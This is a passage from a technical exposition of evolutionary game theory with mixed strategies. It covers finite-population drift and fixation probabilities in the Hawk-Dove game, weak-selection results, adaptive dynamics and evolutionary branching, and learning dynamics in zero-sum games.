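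The rest states, where the mean probability of playing Hawk is $V/C$, form a straight line in the space of possible shares. Chance keeps moving the population off this line, and selection brings it back, usually to a slightly different point. If $V/C = 1/2$ and pure Doves, pure Hawks and animals that play Hawk half the time are equally common, selection halves any shift in the mean in about 17 units of time, whatever the population size $K$. Movement along the line takes a time proportional to $K$.

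The population eventually reaches an end of the line, where one type is missing. If $p_L$ and $p_M$ are both below $V/C$, one of those two is missing, because the mean could not stay at $V/C$ without the third type. In one simulated run with $V/C = 1/2$, a population of 2,000 animals started with equal shares of types 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The middle type died out and the other two remained.

### The chance that the V/C type takes over

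Each trip away from the line and back slightly favours animals that play Hawk with probability $V/C$, because their share grows in proportion to the squared distance of the mean from $V/C$. In this model, with its slower clock, the law for their share $n$ is

$$\frac{d\ln n}{dt} = \frac14\Bigl(m - \frac VC\Bigr)^2.$$

Random drift adds $\mathrm{Var}(x)/K$ to the variance of the mean per unit of time, and selection pulls the mean back towards $V/C$ at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(x)/4$. The average squared distance between the mean and $V/C$ therefore settles at $\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)/K}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)/4} = 2/K$. As a result, the share of the $V/C$ type grows at an average rate of $1/(2K)$. Its random changes have variance $n(1-n)/K$ per unit of time, the same as for a type with no advantage.

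Let $\rho(n)$ be the probability that the $V/C$ type takes over from a share $n$. This probability must stay the same on average as $n$ changes, which requires

$$\frac{n(1-n)}{2K}\,\rho''(n) + \frac{n}{2K}\,\rho'(n) = 0, \qquad \rho(0) = 0, \quad \rho(1) = 1.$$

The population size cancels, and the solution is $\rho(n) = n(2-n)$. From equal thirds, the $V/C$ type takes over with probability 5/9, compared with 1/3 if it had no advantage. In the other 4/9 of cases it dies out and leaves a mixture of pure Hawks and pure Doves. A larger population takes longer to reach one of these outcomes, on average about $K$ units of time, but the probabilities are the same.

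Nunn and colleagues' formula gives 0.505 instead of 5/9. For the Dove share $y$, their paper gives the ratio of the average push to half the variance as $1 - 1/y$, but the noise terms of their model give $-1/y$. They report that their formula agreed with 1,000 simulated runs from each starting mixture at $K = 2{,}000$. The two formulas never differ by more than 0.05, and neither depends on $K$.

A single $V/C$ player who joins a settled population of Hawks and Doves takes over with probability about $2/K$, twice the chance of a neutral newcomer. The reverse change is much rarer. If Hawks and Doves together make up 1 per cent of a population of $V/C$ players, they displace the $V/C$ players with probability $0.01^2$, or one in 10,000. If these were the only three types and newcomers were rare, the population would spend most of its time with everyone playing $V/C$, as Nunn and colleagues also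 expect.

The derivation did not use the other types' mixing probabilities, so $n(2-n)$ holds for any number of other types. With $V/C = 1/2$ and eleven equally common types whose mixing probabilities are 0, 0.1, ..., 1, the balance type has only a 0.17 probability of taking over.

### How a mixture can last

Two types on the same side of $V/C$ do not coexist for long. The one nearer to $V/C$ has the higher payoff. According to Nunn and colleagues, one type is lost after a time of order $K$. This time is shorter when the payoffs differ clearly.

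Two types on opposite sides of $V/C$ tend to persist together, because each has the higher payoff when it is rare. Either type can still die out by chance, but the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with $K$. For pure Hawks and pure Doves with $V/C = 1/2$, this time grows like $e^{K/16}$ in the model, a factor of about 500 for 100 animals and about $10^{54}$ for 2,000.

Nunn and colleagues then let new types arrive at intervals much longer than $K$ but much shorter than this exponential time. When three types are present, one usually dies out before the next mutant appears, but two types on opposite sides usually both survive until then. The population therefore contains at most three types at once and usually returns to one or two.

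The outcome then depends on whether there are types on both sides of $V/C$. Suppose first that all types play Hawk with probability below $V/C$, and that mutations are small and cannot cross $V/C$. A mutant closer to $V/C$ has an advantage that becomes more decisive as $K$ grows. The resident type therefore stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt K$ of $V/C$.

When a resident population of pure Hawks is also present, the mean is already at $V/C$, so types on the lower side earn almost the same at any distance from $V/C$. A mutant nearer to $V/C$ still has a better than neutral chance, but the bias stays small however large $K$ is. The lower type can therefore drift far from $V/C$, and the population remains a mixture.

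The effect of the second group is large. In an all-Dove population with $V/C = 1/2$, a single $V/C$ player has about a 12 per cent chance of taking over in any large population. In a population of 2,000 that is half Hawks and half Doves, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

### The older claim that noise favours a single type

Many researchers expected chance to remove mixtures of types. According to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004), Maynard Smith argued in 1988 that a mixed evolutionarily stable strategy is more likely than a polymorphism in a finite Hawk-Dove population. Nunn and colleagues trace the expectation partly to the "trembling hand", the idea that a good strategy must do well even though players sometimes make mistakes. Since the $V/C$ type gains whenever the mean is disturbed, it seemed almost certain to take over in a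 large population.

Disturbances are smaller in a larger population. The advantage of the $V/C$ type and the random changes in its share both shrink like $1/K$, so neither comes to dominate as the population grows.

Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, compared the two kinds of population in models ranging from simple fluctuating selection to a finite Hawk-Dove game. They concluded that natural selection distinguishes between mixed individuals and mixed populations, but in subtle ways, and that the ESS framework has important limitations. According to Nunn and colleagues, their simulations favoured the all-$V/C$ population, but its probability stayed below 1 however large the population. The formula $n(2-n)$ explains this result.

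Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, reached a similar conclusion in another way. They found that finite population size produces some effects that favor a single type and others that oppose it, both of the same order in the population size. In their simulations, populations evolved to the ESS much less often than earlier work had reported. The probability depended on population size, the type of competition and, as in the example with eleven types, the number and distribution of starting strategies. The independence from $K$ in the model of Nunn and colleagues holds only when $K$ is large enough for selection to act much faster than drift.

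Hines (1982), in *Mutations, perturbations and evolutionarily stable strategies*, calculated that slight mutations increase the diversity of strategies but that slight changes in the payoff rules decrease it.

In a very small population the ESS itself changes. An animal never meets itself, so a lone newcomer meets only residents, while each resident sometimes meets the newcomer. Injuring an opponent then also harms a competitor. Repeating the ESS calculation with these meetings gives

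$$x = \frac VC\cdot\frac{K}{K-2}$$

instead of $V/C$, as long as this is at most 1. With $V/C = 1/3$ the probability of fighting is 0.37 for 20 animals and 0.34 for 100. Neill (2004) reports the same pattern, more fighting in smaller populations and a difference that vanishes as the population grows.

### Weak selection with steady mutation

Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, asked which mixing probabilities are most common in the long run. In their model an individual's fitness is 1 plus $w$ times its payoff, with $w$ so small that payoffs barely affect fitness. An offspring copies its parent with probability $1 - u$ and otherwise draws a new $x$ uniformly at random from 0 to 1. Without selection, the long-run average density would be 1 at every $x$, so selection favours a type if its average density is above 1.

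If mutation is rare ($u$ much smaller than $1/K$), a mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Only two types then compete at a time, so the result depends on an average over all opponents $y$ of

$$E(x,x) + E(x,y) - E(y,x) - E(y,y) = (x-y)\bigl(2B + (A-B)(x+y)\bigr).$$

Integrating over $y$ gives the condition for selection to favour $x$:

$$L(x) = (A-B)x^2 + 2Bx - \frac{A+2B}{3} > 0.$$

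If mutation is frequent, all types are almost equally common and the mean is close to 1/2. The gain from action I is then $(A+B)/2$, and the condition becomes

$$H(x) = \frac{(2x-1)(A+B)}{4} > 0.$$

At intermediate mutation rates, selection favours $x$ when $L(x) + Ku\,H(x) > 0$. Tarnita and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for why the two conditions simply add.

| Game | Favoured when mutation is rare | Most common when mutation is rare | Favoured when mutation is frequent |
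|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma ($A = 1$, $B = 2$) | $x > 0.47$ | 1 | $x > 1/2$ |
| Hawk-Dove ($A = -2$, $B = 1$) | $0 < x < 2/3$ | 1/3 | $x < 1/2$ |
| Coordination ($A = 2$, $B = -1$) | $x > 2/3$ | 1 | $x > 1/2$ |
| Stag hunt ($A = 1$, $B = -3$) | $x < 0.37$ | 0 | $x < 1/2$ |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma $L(x)$ and $H(x)$ both rise with $x$, so pure defection is the most common type at every mutation rate. In the two coordination games $L(x)$ is lowest at the threshold $m^*$, so the balance type is the least common type when mutation is rare.

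Selection favours the $V/C$ type in Hawk-Dove at every mutation rate, but $V/C$ is the most common type only in the limit of rare mutation or when $V/C = 1/2$. Otherwise the most common mixing probability is

$$\hat x = \frac VC + \frac{Ku}{2}\Bigl(\frac VC - \frac12\Bigr),$$

or the nearest pure strategy if this lies outside the interval. With $V/C = 1/3$ and one mutant per generation ($Ku = 1$), it is 1/4, and from four mutants per generation it is pure Dove. Frequent mutation keeps the mean above 1/3 in this case, so types that fight less than the ESS have the higher payoff.

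The differences in density are small. In simulations of only 10 individuals, with $V = 2$, $C = 5$ and $u = 0.1$, the densities stayed within about 2 per cent of 1 and closely followed the predicted curve. That curve peaks at 0.35 rather than at the ESS of 0.4.

The rare-mutation limit describes a different situation from the lasting mixtures of Nunn and colleagues. Selection here is too weak to keep both Hawks and Doves in the population for long, so drift removes one of them before the next mutant arrives. Under strong selection the two coexist for an exponentially long time, and the pairwise calculation would be valid only if mutations were exponentially rare.

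Tarnita and colleagues also compared this game with one that allows only the two pure types. In both games, the risk-dominant pure strategy is the more common of the two, but adding mixed strategies can change whether a pure strategy is more common than average. Without mixed strategies, selection at low mutation favours action I if $A + B > 0$. With them, it favours pure I if $2A + B > 0$ and pure II if $A + 2B < 0$. In Hawk-Dove with $V/C = 1/2$, Hawks and Doves are equally common in both versions, but both are rarer than average when mixed strategies are available.

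### One opponent or several

In *Discrete versus continuous models in evolutionary dynamics*, Chalub and Souza (2008) studied the Moran process, in which at each step one individual dies at random and another reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness. There is no mutation, so eventually everybody descends from one individual. Selection is weak, with fitness differences proportional to $1/K$.

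They consider a population of only two types, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each a mixed strategy. If type $x_1$ starts with share $z$, it takes over with probability

$$\frac{\int_0^z F(y)\,dy}{\int_0^1 F(y)\,dy}, \qquad F(y) = \exp\Bigl(-K\int_0^y (x_1 - x_2)\bigl(B + (A-B)m(v)\bigr)\,dv\Bigr),$$

where $m(v) = x_2 + v(x_1 - x_2)$ is the mean when a share $v$ plays $x_1$, and $A$ and $B$ are differences in fitness. The expression inside the inner integral is the payoff advantage of $x_1$ over $x_2$. If $x_2 = V/C$ in Hawk-Dove, the advantage is always negative, $F$ rises with $y$, and $x_1$ takes over with a probability below $z$. The $V/C$ type therefore has better than neutral odds against any other single type. In a population of 1,000 with $V = 0.02$ and $C = 0.06$, where half the animals are pure Hawks and half play $V/C$, the Hawks take over in about 1.5 per cent of cases.

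An individual who plays the ESS is better equipped to win against one other type at a time. Chalub and Souza conclude that this holds in any contest, but against Hawks and Doves together the mean is already at $V/C$, so the $V/C$ type has no steady advantage and its odds are much lower, at $n(2-n)$.

Their general theorem is that $x_2$ does better than neutral against $x_1$ from every starting share exactly when the replicator equation leads from $x_1$ to $x_2$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the type that defects more often therefore has the better odds. In a coordination game, the higher $x$ has the better odds if both types are above $m^*$, and the lower $x$ if both are below it. If the types lie on opposite sides of $m^*$, which one has the better odds depends on the starting shares.

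*Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* proves when a large population follows the replicator equation, for any number of mixed strategies. Fitness is $(1-w) + w\times\text{payoff}$. If $w$ shrinks as the population size $K$ grows, the limit depends on $wK$, which measures selection relative to drift. If $wK$ grows without limit, only the replicator term remains. If $wK$ approaches a positive constant, both the replicator and drift terms remain, and if it goes to zero, only drift remains. Under strong selection, where $w$ does not shrink, the limit is a modified replicator equation without drift.

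These limits hold over a fixed span of time. In Hawk-Dove, drift along the line of rest states takes a time that grows with $K$, so the limits can miss drift that appears over longer periods. Chalub and Souza make the same point for two pure types, where the Hawk share ends at $V/C$ without drift but one type eventually takes over with drift. In games without a stable mixture, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and coordination games, one type takes over in the equations both with and without drift, and their long-run probabilities agree closely when selection is strong compared with drift.

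### Drift in the Prisoner's Dilemma and coordination games

Drift can preserve a little cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because two types with nearly equal $x$ have nearly equal payoffs. Suppose that always defecting gives 1 per cent higher fitness than always cooperating, whatever the others do, and that 1,000 individuals all defect with probability 0.9. A newcomer who always defects has an advantage of only 0.1 per cent, and takes over with probability $1.58/K$ by Taylor and colleagues' formula for constant fitness. In a population of pure defectors, a newcomer who defects with probability 0.9 takes over with probability $0.58/K$, more than a third as often. A pure cooperator among pure defectors takes over with probability less than one in two million.

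In large populations with stronger selection, this effect is small. In an interactive game simulation on the website EvoLudo, 10,000 individuals cooperate 99 per cent of the time at first, but their willingness to cooperate declines to zero.

In a coordination game, chance can carry the mean across the threshold. Mixed strategies do not change the probability of this as long as the types still vary. Selection changes the mean at a rate equal to the gain times $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and the noise in the mean has variance $\mathrm{Var}(x)/K$, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ affects only the speed of the process. Take $A = 2$ and $B = -1$, with payoffs as growth rates and a starting mean of 1/4. A population of pure types then ends at the better convention with a probability of about 2 per cent if $K = 100$, and less than one in ten billion if $K = 1{,}000$. A population of mixed types can also lose its variation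 before reaching either convention and stop at an intermediate $x$.

The better convention can spread from a single individual in a population of intermediate size. Taylor and colleagues give a coordination game with $a = 2.9$, $b = 1.8$, $c = 2.2$ and $d = 2$, whose threshold is 2/9. In populations of 10 to 76, a single I-player among II-players takes over with probability above $1/K$, the neutral value. In populations of 77 or more, selection against rare I-players pushes the probability below $1/K$. In populations of 3 or fewer, the payoffs from meetings between unlike players matter most. A II-player gets 2.2 from such a meeting and an I-player gets 1.8, so selection favours II.

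## Small mutational steps and payoffs that are not linear

The replicator equation acts on many types at once. Adaptive dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology, starts with a single resident type, so everyone has the same mixing probability $x$. Occasionally a mutant appears with a slightly different probability $y$. It is rare at first, so nearly all its opponents are residents. It dies out if it earns less than they do and spreads if it earns more. The method assumes that a mutant that spreads replaces the residents before the next mutant appears. Evolution then consists of small steps from one resident type to the next.

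### The path in each game

The mutant's advantage over the residents is

$$E(y, x) - E(x, x) = \bigl(B + (A-B)x\bigr)(y - x).$$

The first factor is the gain from action I among the residents. When it is positive, only mutants with $y > x$ spread. When it is negative, only mutants with $y < x$ do. If upward and downward mutations are equally common, the resident type changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\bigl(B + (A-B)x\bigr),$$

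where $k$ depends on how often mutants appear and how far they step. We can treat $k$ as a constant.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, the equation is $dx/dt = k(2 - x)$. The probability of defecting rises from any starting value, and a population of pure cooperators reaches pure defection at time $0.69/k$. Selection without mutation stops at the type most likely to defect among those present at the start, but here mutation keeps adding types that defect more often until $x = 1$.

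In the coordination example, $dx/dt = k(3x - 1)$. The distance between $x$ and the threshold $1/3$ grows exponentially, and the population ends at the convention on the side of the threshold where it started. In Hawk-Dove with $V = 2$ and $C = 6$, $dx/dt = k(1 - 3x)$, and the resident type moves towards $V/C = 1/3$.

The mean moves in these same directions under the replicator equation. Day and Taylor (2003) explain in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games* that the directions match because both equations multiply the gain by the variance of $x$. This variance is constant for a narrow cluster of constant width and $m(1-m)$ for two pure types.

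### Why the method fails at V/C

When all residents play Hawk with probability $V/C$, every mutant gets the same payoff as the residents, so adaptive dynamics cannot predict which mutants will spread.

The difficulty begins slightly earlier, when the resident $x$ is just below $V/C$ and the mutant $y$ is just above it. A rare $y$ among residents of type $x$ has the advantage $(B-A)(V/C - x)(y - x)$, and a rare $x$ among residents of type $y$ has the advantage $(B-A)(y - V/C)(y - x)$. Both are positive, so each type can invade the other and neither replaces the other.

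For example, let mutations change $x$ by 0.01 and let $V/C = 1/3$. The resident type climbs from 0.10 to 0.33 one step at a time. A mutant at 0.34 then spreads, but only until it makes up a third of the population. The mean of $x$ is then exactly $1/3$, and every later mutant earns the same as everyone else. Nunn and colleagues point out that the method requires one type to exclude the other before the next mutant arises, but Hawks and Doves coexist too long for that to happen.

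If the population starts with an even spread of types, the replicator equation leaves a quarter of the animals fighting more than half the time. After a series of small mutational steps, every animal instead fights with a probability within about 0.01 of $1/3$. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the variation available to selection.

### Two ways to break the tie

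Dieckmann and Metz (2006), in *Surprising Evolutionary Predictions from Enhanced Ecological Realism*, regard the tie as an accident of the model that almost any added detail would remove. They use a pairwise invasibility plot, which has the resident type on the horizontal axis and the mutant type on the vertical axis, and marks the combinations in which the mutant spreads. In Hawk-Dove, the boundaries of the marked regions are the diagonal, where mutant and resident are identical, and a vertical line at $V/C$, where every mutant ties. If the vertical line tilts one way, $V/C$ or a point near it becomes a strict ESS, and if it tilts the other way, mutants on both sides of that point can invade.

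Their version of the game has separate generations. Each animal has a basic number of offspring $R$ plus its payoffs from an average of $r$ contests. Crowding then reduces everyone's offspring by the same factor, so this change alone preserves the tie.

They then let the prize vary between generations, with equal chances of being multiplied or divided by a fixed factor, so its geometric mean stays at $V$. A type's long-run success now depends on the product of its reproduction rates over the generations. At the new equilibrium, a mutant that fights more often by $\delta$ reproduces at $1 + g\delta$ times the residents' rate when the prize is large and $1 - g\delta$ times their rate when it is small, for some number $g$. The product is $1 - g^2\delta^2$, which is below 1 whether $\delta$ is positive or negative, so the equilibrium type resists all mutants. It can also invade a mixture of Hawks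 and Doves, because an animal that mixes has a steadier number of offspring.

Selection against the pure types can be weak. With $V = 0.5$, $C = 1$, $R = 2$, one contest per generation and a prize of either 1 or 0.25, the ESS is to fight with probability 0.59. Among residents of this type, pure Hawks decline by about 0.06 per cent per generation and pure Doves by about 0.13 per cent. In a population of a few hundred animals, random drift would matter more than these differences.

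Dieckmann and Metz also let the number of contests depend on an animal's strategy. The rate at which two animals meet is the product of their individual rates, and an animal's own rate is

$$r(x) = r_0 + r_1(x - V/C) + r_2(x - V/C)^2.$$

Every type earns the same positive payoff per contest against residents at $V/C$, so animals that have more contests earn more in total. Suppose first that $r_1 = 0$. If $r_2$ is negative, animals at $V/C$ have the most contests, and $V/C$ becomes a strict ESS. If $r_2$ is positive, animals that are more aggressive or more peaceful than the residents have more contests and can invade.

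The population still evolves towards $V/C$ when $r_2$ is positive but small. With $V = 0.5$, $C = 1$ and $r_0 = 1$, this holds if $r_2$ is below 2. Once there, the population splits into two groups that move apart, which biologists call evolutionary branching. Because $V/C = 1/2$ in this example, the groups end as pure Hawks and pure Doves. In other cases, according to Dieckmann and Metz, the two final types may be mixed strategies.

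The linear term $r_1$, which makes Hawks seek contests and Doves avoid them, or the reverse, makes branching harder. When $r_1$ and $r_2$ are both small, the population branches only if $r_2$ exceeds roughly $r_1^2/r_0$.

Dieckmann and Metz suggest that only features of a game that survive such changes are likely to matter in biology. In Hawk-Dove, the mean stays near $V/C$ under these changes, but the starting distribution no longer has a permanent influence. Weak mutation had the same effect.

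### Why mixing probabilities alone cannot branch

Branching requires a type that the population evolves towards but that does worse than mutants on both sides once it is common. Such a type is convergence stable, because a slightly displaced population evolves back to it, but it is not evolutionarily stable, because mutants can invade it. It therefore meets only one of the two conditions for continuous stability. In Hawk-Dove, $V/C$ is convergence stable. The second condition depends on how the mutant's payoff curves with its own $y$, and this payoff is linear.

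For payoffs that are linear in an individual's own strategy, the two conditions become one if the test for evolutionary stability takes account of the newcomers' effect on the mean. Suppose a small share $\varepsilon$ of newcomers with probability $y$ joins residents at $m^*$. The mean becomes $m = m^* + \varepsilon(y - m^*)$. Convergence stability requires

$$(m - m^*)\bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr) < 0.$$

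Dividing by $\varepsilon$ turns $m - m^*$ into $y - m^*$, and the left side becomes the newcomers' payoff minus the residents'. The inequality therefore also means that the newcomers earn less, which is the ESS condition. Day and Taylor conclude that branching cannot occur in linear games.

The proof allows the payoffs of the two actions to depend on the population mean in any way, including nonlinearly. Branching requires an individual's payoff to be nonlinear in its own strategy.

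### Games in which players choose how much to invest

Such curvature arises naturally when a strategy is an amount of effort instead of a probability. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, review a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who invests $z$ against an opponent who invests $w$ earns $\beta(w) - \kappa(z)$, the benefit of the opponent's investment minus the cost of the player's own. Investing more only raises a player's costs, so investment evolves to zero whatever the shapes of $\beta$ and $\kappa$.

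Repeated meetings change this only under some rules. If players base each investment on the opponent's last one, cooperation rises, becomes vulnerable to defectors and collapses, in endless cycles. If they base it on their own last payoff, cooperation can persist, provided small investments bring large enough benefits.

In the continuous snowdrift game, a player also benefits from its own investment and earns $\beta(z + w) - \kappa(z)$. The two-action snowdrift game has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Hauert's *Origin of Cooperators and Defectors* gives the example of yeast cells that secrete an enzyme to digest the sugar around them. Neighbouring cells can use the digested sugar without making the enzyme, but if no cell makes it, they all starve.

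Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, found that a uniform population playing this game often splits into large investors and others who invest very little. To see why, suppose that benefits and costs are quadratic:

$$\beta(s) = \beta_1 s + \beta_2 s^2, \qquad \kappa(z) = \kappa_1 z + \kappa_2 z^2.$$

If residents invest $x$, selection favours a slightly larger investment when $\beta'(2x) - \kappa'(x)$ is positive. If this expression is zero at an intermediate investment, three outcomes are possible.

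- If $\kappa_2 < 2\beta_2$, the population evolves away from this point, as in a coordination game.
- If $\kappa_2$ exceeds both $2\beta_2$ and $\beta_2$, the population evolves to this point and stays there.
- If $2\beta_2 < \kappa_2 < \beta_2 < 0$, the population evolves to this point and then branches.

When no such point exists, investment evolves to zero or to its maximum.

Curvature alone can decide the outcome, as the following example shows. Let investments range from 0 to 1 and let $\beta(s) = 8s - 2s^2$. Consider three cost functions that all equal 0 at $z = 0$ and 4 at $z = 1$. The payoffs between players who invest all or nothing are then the same in all three games. With "invest nothing" as action I, they are $a = 0$, $b = 6$, $c = 2$ and $d = 4$, so $A = -2$ and $B = 2$. This is a Hawk-Dove game with its balance point at $1/2$.

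| Cost of investing $z$ | Advantage of a mutant $y$ when residents invest 1/2 | What evolves |
|---|---|---|
| $5z - z^2$ | $-(y - \frac12)^2$ | everyone invests 1/2 |
| $6z - 2z^2$ | 0 | the mean is 1/2, and the spread depends on the start |
| $7z - 3z^2$ | $(y - \frac12)^2$ | half invest 1, half invest 0 |

In the middle row, the curvatures of the cost and the benefit cancel, so a player's payoff is linear in its own investment. The mutant's advantage is the same as in the Hawk-Dove game with mixing probabilities. In the bottom row, the cost levels off more strongly than the benefit, so a very large or very small investment gives a higher payoff than a moderate one.

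Each player earns 3.25 when everyone invests $1/2$, and branching lowers the average to 3. Each would earn 4.05 if everyone invested 0.9, but then players who invested slightly less would earn more.

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts evenly spread reaches the same outcomes. In the top row it narrows around $1/2$, with a variance that eventually falls like $1/(2t)$, and in the bottom row it accumulates at the two ends. Curvature therefore removes the dependence on the starting distribution, but weak curvature does so slowly. If the cost differed from the middle row by only a hundredth as much as in the bottom row, the density at the two ends would take about 400 units of time to grow by a factor of $e$ relative to the density at $1/2$. The mean would have settled long before then.

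Mutation also has a different effect when payoffs curve downwards. For the payoff $-x^2 + 2axy$ with $a < 1$, Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok found that the final distribution is a bell curve with variance $\sqrt\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the mutation strength. The bell curve narrows to a single type as mutation becomes weaker, while the Hawk-Dove population with mixing probabilities keeps its spread.

With other cost and benefit functions, the same game can have both a threshold and a branching point, as Hauert shows for a benefit proportional to $\sqrt{z + w}$ and a logarithmic cost. In another of Hauert's simulations, the upper branch levels off at an intermediate investment, so branching does not always end with players at both extremes.

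### Players who adjust their own probabilities

In all the models so far, individuals keep the $x$ they are born with, and the population changes through reproduction and mutation. Pinasco, Rodriguez-Cartabia and Saintier (2020), in *Evolutionary game theory in mixed strategies*, instead let individuals learn. After each game, both players raise the probability of the action that won and lower the probability of the one that lost. If both chose the same action, their probabilities stay the same.

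The theorems concern zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With two actions, action I wins an amount $A$ from action II, and two players who choose the same action get nothing. In the notation used here $A = B$, so action I is always better, as Defect is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorems therefore do not cover Hawk-Dove or coordination games.

A player with probability $x$ and a random opponent choose different actions with probability $x(1-m) + (1-x)m = x + m - 2xm$. Action I wins every such game, so for very small adjustments each player's probability rises at the rate

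$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A\,h(x)\,(x + m - 2xm), \qquad h(x) = \min\{x(1-x),\,c_0\}.$$

The factor $h(x)$ sets the size of the adjustment. It is a constant $c_0$ over most of the interval and shrinks to zero at both ends, which keeps $x$ between 0 and 1. The density of players then satisfies

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\Bigl[A\,h(x)\,(x + m - 2xm)\,P\Bigr] = 0.$$

This is a transport equation, in which individuals move along the interval, so learning can produce types that were absent at the start. Under the replicator equation, individuals stay at the same $x$, and only the number at each $x$ changes.

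While all players are in the region where $h = c_0$, averaging their rates gives $dm/dt = 2c_0A\,m(1-m)$. This is the two-type replicator equation with time rescaled, even though every player may be using a mixed strategy. The variance of $x$ does not appear in the equation. A population in which everyone has the same $x$ cannot change under selection, but it does change under learning, because two identical players often choose different actions and learn from the result.

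Pinasco and colleagues prove that every player who starts above $x = 0$ ends at $x = 1$, while those who start exactly at 0 stay there. In one simulation, 300 of 1,000 players started at 0 and the rest were spread between 0 and 0.3. By the end, the 300 still never played the winning action and the other 700 always did. Under the replicator equation, the same starting population would concentrate at its highest type, so everyone would play the winning action with probability close to 0.3.

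The players at 0 stay there only because the adjustment is zero at the ends of the interval. They still meet opponents who beat them, and if the rule let them move even slightly away from 0, they would also reach $x = 1$.
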